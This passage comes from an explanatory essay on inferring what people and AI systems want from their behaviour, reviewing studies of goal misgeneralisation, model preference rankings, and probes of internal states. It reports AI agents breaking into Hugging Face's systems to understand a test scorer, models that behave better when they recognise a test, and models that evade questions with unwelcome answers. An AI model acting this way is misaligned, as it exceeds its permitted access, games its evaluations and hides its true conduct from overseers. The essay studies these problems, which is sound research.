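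An observer could also trust people's judgements about their own mistakes. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* points out that people recognise some of their behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do, unless the stakes are too small to bother. This suggests the rule that a behaviour is a mistake if the person stops it once she understands it. In the case of the lost draft, the rule plausibly implies that the woman was mistaken to leave the manuscript shut, because she would open it if she learned that the draft was still there. The rule works less well for procrastination, which people often understand perfectly and continue anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's views of their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational when somebody argues with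 them. An observer who relied on these views would have to decide which of them to believe.

Economists often make assumptions about beliefs or rewards instead, as Köszegi and Rabin do about what a dollar is worth to their gambler. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that choices alone do not determine an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once, so researchers have to fix some of them to learn the others. If they assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, they can use the player's choices to study the player's beliefs. Or they can assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and study their rewards. The second assumption would mislead the man on the train, since it implies that the woman knew her draft was on the laptop.

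### Assuming a short list of errors

Observers often know something about how an agent falls short, and may know, for instance, that it rarely looks far ahead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use such knowledge to estimate wants and errors together. Their model allows an agent to discount the future, sometimes look only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action, and occasionally make choices unrelated to what it values.

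A list like this makes experiments useful again. Suppose writing costs one woman 6 in effort today and brings her 10 later, but she looks beyond today on only three days out of ten. On those days writing is worth +4 to her, so she writes, and on the others she considers only the −6 and watches films. Another woman faces the same effort but a later benefit of only 5, so writing is worth −1 to her. She always looks ahead, but on six days out of ten she lapses and is equally likely to choose either activity, so she also writes on three days out of ten.

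Now a friend offers each of them an immediate treat worth 2 for writing.

| | Days of writing out of ten, without the treat | Days of writing out of ten, with the treat |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to write, seldom looks ahead | 3 | 3 |
| Does not want to write, often lapses | 3 | 7 |

The treat doesn't change what the short-sighted woman does, because she sees only today and −4 still looks bad to her. For the other woman, writing is now worth +1, so she writes on the four days when she doesn't lapse and on half of the other six. An observer who is sure that these are the only two possibilities can tell the women apart within a few weeks. But he would need further experiments if the woman who wants to write might also be insulted by the offer, or if the other might be eager to please her friend. The more possibilities he has to consider, the more experiments he would need.

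Abels and colleagues applied their model to language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, and behaviour that looks selfish may come from a failure to plan ahead. Allowing for errors predicted choices that the researchers had held back better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game had some success in predicting the others. These results are good reasons to use the model for forecasting, but they don't show that it has separated wants from errors correctly, since a different division could give the same forecasts. The researchers had one outside check, because they had instructed the language models to adopt particular priorities, and the inferred preferences broadly matched them. However, their model includes only errors familiar from people, and a language model may make others.

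*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes narrower assumptions about error and so gets more precise results. It studies competitive games in which both players follow the noisy-choice model. An observer who assumes he knows the overall size of the players' rewards can work out both what they care about and how precisely they choose, as long as they don't choose completely at random and their behaviour separates the effects of the different things they might care about. If he is wrong about the size, he can still work out how much each thing matters relative to the others.

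*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still finding out how to get what it wants. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, he can infer which action it prefers in each situation, but in general nothing else about its preferences. He might learn that the woman prefers writing to films and visiting her sister, but not which of the other two she prefers. He can learn more under the noisy-choice model, which assumes that the agent sometimes makes mistakes and makes worse ones less often, because he can then infer how bad each mistake is for the agent from how often it occurs. The paper warns that this model describes people's limits poorly, since it assumes they estimate the value of every action perfectly before they choose.

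### When the person misjudges how things went

Someone may also choose sensibly but misperceive the results of her choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from experience which is best, while an observer sees only the picks.

Suppose the woman's writing goes well on 60 per cent of mornings and 30 per cent of evenings, but she is hard on herself and notices only half of her successes. She will come to believe that mornings succeed 30 per cent of the time and evenings 15 per cent. Another woman judges her work accurately, and her writing does go well at those lower rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both women start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, any given sequence of mornings and evenings is as likely for one as for the other. An observer can only guess which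 woman he is watching, however long he watches.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it depends on the person's beliefs. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose it by making an option the user is confident about fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will lose confidence in the option and try another, while a biased one will discount the failures and keep choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, the observer can make his chance of error as small as he likes with a limited number of failures. It is still unknown whether he could detect this bias by watching without interfering.

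The same test would not expose the woman who overlooks her successes. She recognises every failure, just as an unbiased person does, so both would give up in the same way. The test works for confirmation bias only because the observer assumes that the user wants the option to succeed. A woman who kept writing every morning through fifty bad sessions might be deceiving herself about how well they were going, or she might love to write.

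## Inferring what an AI system wants from tests

The developers of an AI system can put it through thousands of situations, start it afresh each time, and record the numbers inside it while it works, whereas the man on the train can't rerun even one journey in a quieter carriage. But they still share his problem, because a system can behave exactly as they hoped in every situation they tried and do something else in the next one.

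### Training that fits two goals

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind described a clear case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent in a simulated world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changed each time, and the agent did not know it at the start. During training, a second character that knew the order often went round the spheres in front of the agent. The agent learned to follow this expert and usually got the order right on its first try.

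This behaviour fitted two goals: visiting the spheres in the right order and following whoever was there. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the expert with a character that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent could observe the reward it was losing, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

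This kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its developers did not intend, is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from an ordinary breakdown, such as when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Nobody would infer a goal from that. The developers had not rewarded the wrong thing either, since the agent never earned anything just for following the expert. In training, following the expert and visiting the spheres correctly led to the same places.

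A language model can make the same mistake after seeing a few examples. The researchers showed a model called Gopher ten conversations in which a computer asked a person for the two unknown values in an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, then worked out the answer. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The ten conversations fitted both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask something before you answer".

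A system can also end up with a goal that lies between the candidates. In another of the experiments, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which were useful only while monsters were present. The researchers trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games, which were long enough that it often destroyed them all. It then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less so than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced the monster-free stage, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

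More varied training therefore fixed the problem, much as a second layout of the house could show whether the woman wanted to write. But the developers had to know which variation mattered, and many features of the world never vary during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the Covid pandemic to book restaurant tables for Alice and her friends. It might keep booking them during the pandemic, when she would rather meet by video call.

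They define a goal by behaviour alone. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system does the corresponding task well there, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, so under their definition there is "no unique revealed objective". They designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

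### What a model learns from someone's choices

The same ambiguity arises when an AI system has to learn what a person wants. Suppose an assistant books the woman's train tickets. She has always chosen the quiet carriage, which has always been at the front. One day it is at the back, and the assistant has to decide whether she likes quiet or sitting at the front.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test built on this plan. The researchers paired values, such as avoiding harm or correcting past mistakes, with surface features, such as formal or informal language. A language model read a series of choices in which a user always preferred, say, the formal option that avoided harm to the informal one that corrected mistakes. The researchers then swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal option that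 avoided harm or a formal one that corrected mistakes.

The experiment covered 400 combinations of values, features and settings. Each combination had ten test questions for each of three numbers of examples. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers. They predicted the choice that matched the value only 30 per cent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

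| Instructions to the model | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
| Reason step by step before answering | 25% |
| Predict from the underlying value | 33% |

The models did no better with 40 examples than with a handful. This is unsurprising, because the value and the feature always occurred together, so every example fitted both explanations equally well. For the same reason, the 30 per cent measures which explanation the models favour when the evidence fits both, and is not an error rate. A user who always chose formal options might really care about formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable.

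The bottom row is harder to excuse, since those instructions told the models which kind of explanation to use. The models seem to have had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices. When the researchers named the value in a separate check, the models identified the matching options with high accuracy. People who were told the value also did well, predicting the choice that fitted it in 91 per cent of 200 trials, but this doesn't show how well people would do on the benchmark itself. The newest models in the study date from April 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

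### Fitting a ranking to a model's answers

Researchers have also tried to find out what language models prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

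They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

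Such utilities were better at predicting answers the researchers had held back when the language model was larger. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer with size, falling below 1 per cent in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, so these models were not answering at random. But a simple rule can be as consistent as a real ranking. For example, a model that always picked the alphabetically first description would never produce a circle.

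Open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, gave better evidence that the utilities were meaningful. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. However, these were still only verbal answers to hypothetical questions.

The most widely discussed result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

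utility of *N* lives = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

They could use two such curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For example, if *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first equal one in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They concluded that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

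### Adding "no preference" to the answers

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had helped to produce this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points, each favouring one country or the other, and the second added a middle point for "no preference". On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On the five-point scale, it chose the middle point in every comparison.

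The ranking may be real despite the neutral answers, because a model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply, just as people learn what to say about their prejudices. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and chosen at random whenever it had to choose, no steady ranking would have appeared. The cause may have been a slight association with a country's name that would never affect a decision in which the model could treat people equally. That would be much less alarming than a settled view that some lives are worth a tenth of others. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their result doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure.

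Their other experiments show how easily the form of a question can change the answer. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, varying whether the answer options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. So a researcher comparing a model with public opinion might place it closer to one country or another depending on the order of the answer options.

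The models also judged pairs of job application letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before judging considerably changed several of its apparent preferences. So did telling it to act as a careers adviser instead of a hiring manager, although an adviser's idea of a good letter may reasonably differ a little from a manager's.

Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it computes a score for each, and the gap between the scores gives the exact odds. An observer therefore doesn't have to estimate the odds from repeated answers, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that in this sense a model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's. But a differently worded question produces different scores, and even exact odds don't show whether a model has a strong preference or just chooses with little randomness.

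### Making the model do what it picks

When a model says it would prefer a parrot, its answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to get closer to real choices by making 20 models carry out the task they picked. In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and a longer one with exactly twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically. Others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

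When Wang and colleagues compared tasks that needed equal amounts of text, the models usually chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious. The gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The researchers call this tedium aversion, and point out that it can't be just a wish to write less, since the models did not avoid long creative tasks to the same degree.

Another possible explanation is that models trained to avoid errors pick the shorter list because it gives them fewer chances to make a mistake. A model is more likely to make a mistake in 160 temperature conversions than in 80, but this doesn't apply to metaphors, which have no wrong answers. A task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as writing the same word many times, would help to separate the two explanations.

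In a second experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write freely, which mostly produced contemplative essays, and then used a language model to work out questions that would lead to such essays. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others. But the models also preferred well-written questions in general, and a language model had helped to write the leisure questions, while members of the public had written the rest. Some of the preference may therefore be for the prose rather than the subject, since the two varied together, much as values and surface features did in the benchmark.

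The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question over one without this feature only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of flattery, in which a model that no longer praises people's bad work prefers not to discuss it. The size of the effect depends on which questions are labelled as having unwelcome answers, and the language models that labelled them agreed only moderately.

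Some choices had little to do with the tasks. Given two equally attractive Quora questions, six of the 20 models would choose the one in their favoured position, first or second, at least three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated and removed the effect of position when they ranked the questions, but kept it when they measured consistency, arguing that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair as a description of behaviour. But when strongly biased models were left out, the trend towards greater consistency in more capable models was weaker for the Quora questions and no longer statistically significant for a set of work tasks.

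Whether these choices are "revealed preferences" in the economist's sense depends on whether doing the task matters to the model. A person who picks the longer list loses an hour, but nobody knows whether a language model loses anything. Wang and colleagues avoid the question by using "preference" to mean a disposition to choose. This is close to Samuelson's usage, which also makes no claim about what underlies the choice.

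Other recent studies suggest that a model's words, choices and efforts are only loosely consistent. According to Wang and colleagues, Huang and others (2026) found that different models state nearly identical values but often behave inconsistently with them, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence within models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried using what models prefer as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. This last result casts some doubt on the view that the fitted utilities describe what models want. Similarly, if the woman said she loved a certain café but would do nothing extra for a free lunch there, her friends would begin to doubt that she did.

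### Systems that recognise a test

Many language models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its good test results are weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

An AI system's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the measured rate of this awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run.

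Suppose a badly behaved model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and never misbehaves in those it does. If it recognises none of them, it has about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten in a row. If it has a 20 per cent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all ten rises to about six in 1,000, so ten clean results are still strong evidence that a model isn't of this kind. But if the tests share a giveaway, so that the model has a 20 per cent chance of recognising all ten and otherwise recognises none, its chance of passing is slightly more than 20 per cent, and another hundred tests with the same giveaway would hardly reduce it.

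Measuring a model's awareness of tests is difficult because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would recognise every test. Researchers therefore have to show it ordinary use as well as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides transcripts of both. Researchers can use them to measure how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is, so that test designers can see which tests to repair.

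Researchers often look for test awareness in what a model writes, such as a remark in its reasoning that the situation seems artificial. But a model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models whose internal workings can be inspected. It compared whether their internal states distinguished tests from ordinary use, whether their text mentioned being in a test, and whether altering the internal states changed their behaviour. The three results did not consistently match. In one family of models, the awareness was present before the developers trained the model to act as an assistant. Further training on example answers strengthened it, and later stages left it about the same.

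Wang and colleagues think their results are fairly safe from this problem, because a model that knew it was in a test would still have to do the task it chose, and would have no obvious "right" choice. This argument is convincing for crossword clues and metaphors, but less so for questions with unwelcome answers, where a model could easily guess what its developers would like to see.

### Judging the motive for a break-in

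Researchers also need to infer motives outside designed experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It reported in August that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

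The break-in alone could not have shown which aim the agents had, since either might have led to it. An investigator would also want to know what the agents looked for once inside, and whether they used any answers they came across. Their written reasoning is useful too, but it has the weaknesses of a stated preference, and a model may not write down everything that affects what it does.

The two motives should also lead to different behaviour. An agent that only wanted answers should lose interest in a place it knows has none, whereas an agent that wanted to understand the scorer might keep going. Yet the agents may have wanted to understand the scorer only to get a higher score, and stealing the answers would have served that purpose too. In that case, the motives METR distinguished would be two means to the same goal, and an agent that could not use one might try the other.

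### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn in a maze scores much higher on this measure than one that wanders at random.

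In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections concern ability. If every route leads to the same place, a mouse that badly wants to get there moves no differently from one that doesn't care. A mouse may also want the cheese but be bad at mazes. Everitt and colleagues (2025) address part of this by first measuring what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

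A deeper objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want the cheese now, or only to claim it for later. An experimenter can test any two of these possibilities against each other by changing what is in the maze, but can always think of a further distinction. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

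This seems right about the most detailed descriptions, but some descriptions are still better than others. When the agent among the spheres had a misleading guide, "follows its partner" predicted its behaviour better than "visits the spheres in the right order". A developer deciding whether to release a system may need only that much detail. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, though they would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

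### Looking inside

Developers can look for goals inside a system instead. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact about the system's situation or behaviour from the numbers inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will find goals, because two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow.

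Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its internal settings. The probes did no better than chance. This shows that a network's goal need not be obvious from its settings, but it is weak evidence about large language models, because the networks were very simple and the probes were given only their fixed settings, not their activity while running. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the kind of probe they used may explain the result.

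Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes differently, to look for a system's beliefs. They did this as part of Project Telos, which is developing methods for detecting goals in AI systems. They told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so it was not just moving towards one particular corner.

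The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. If the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it and went through. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts. Three quarters of its mistaken moves on these grids went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this association competed with its instructions.

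A model may make a wrong move because it was not really trying to reach the goal, or because it was trying but was wrong about where things were. The same two explanations are possible for the woman who thinks her draft is lost. To tell them apart in the model, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its move. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was poor at finding walls.

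On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues think this suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

Chance must account for some of these matches, because there are only four possible moves and on an open grid two of them often lead towards the goal. The match rate was 88.4 per cent on the most open grids where the model made mistakes, but only 37.4 per cent in mazes, where fewer moves are right. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). The probe therefore gives at best an imperfect reading of whatever the model was relying on.

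A probe can also find information that a system holds but doesn't use. To check whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. If the model had been using the map at the points where the probe read it, its moves should have changed. Replacing the activity in a single layer at those points had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the points where the model read the grid or was about to give its move. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the map they reconstructed causes the model's behaviour.

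They also knew the goal in advance because they had written it into the instructions, so they could check whether the model's mistakes made sense given that goal. An investigator who doesn't know a system's goal would have to guess one first, and a blurred enough map could make many wrong guesses look right.
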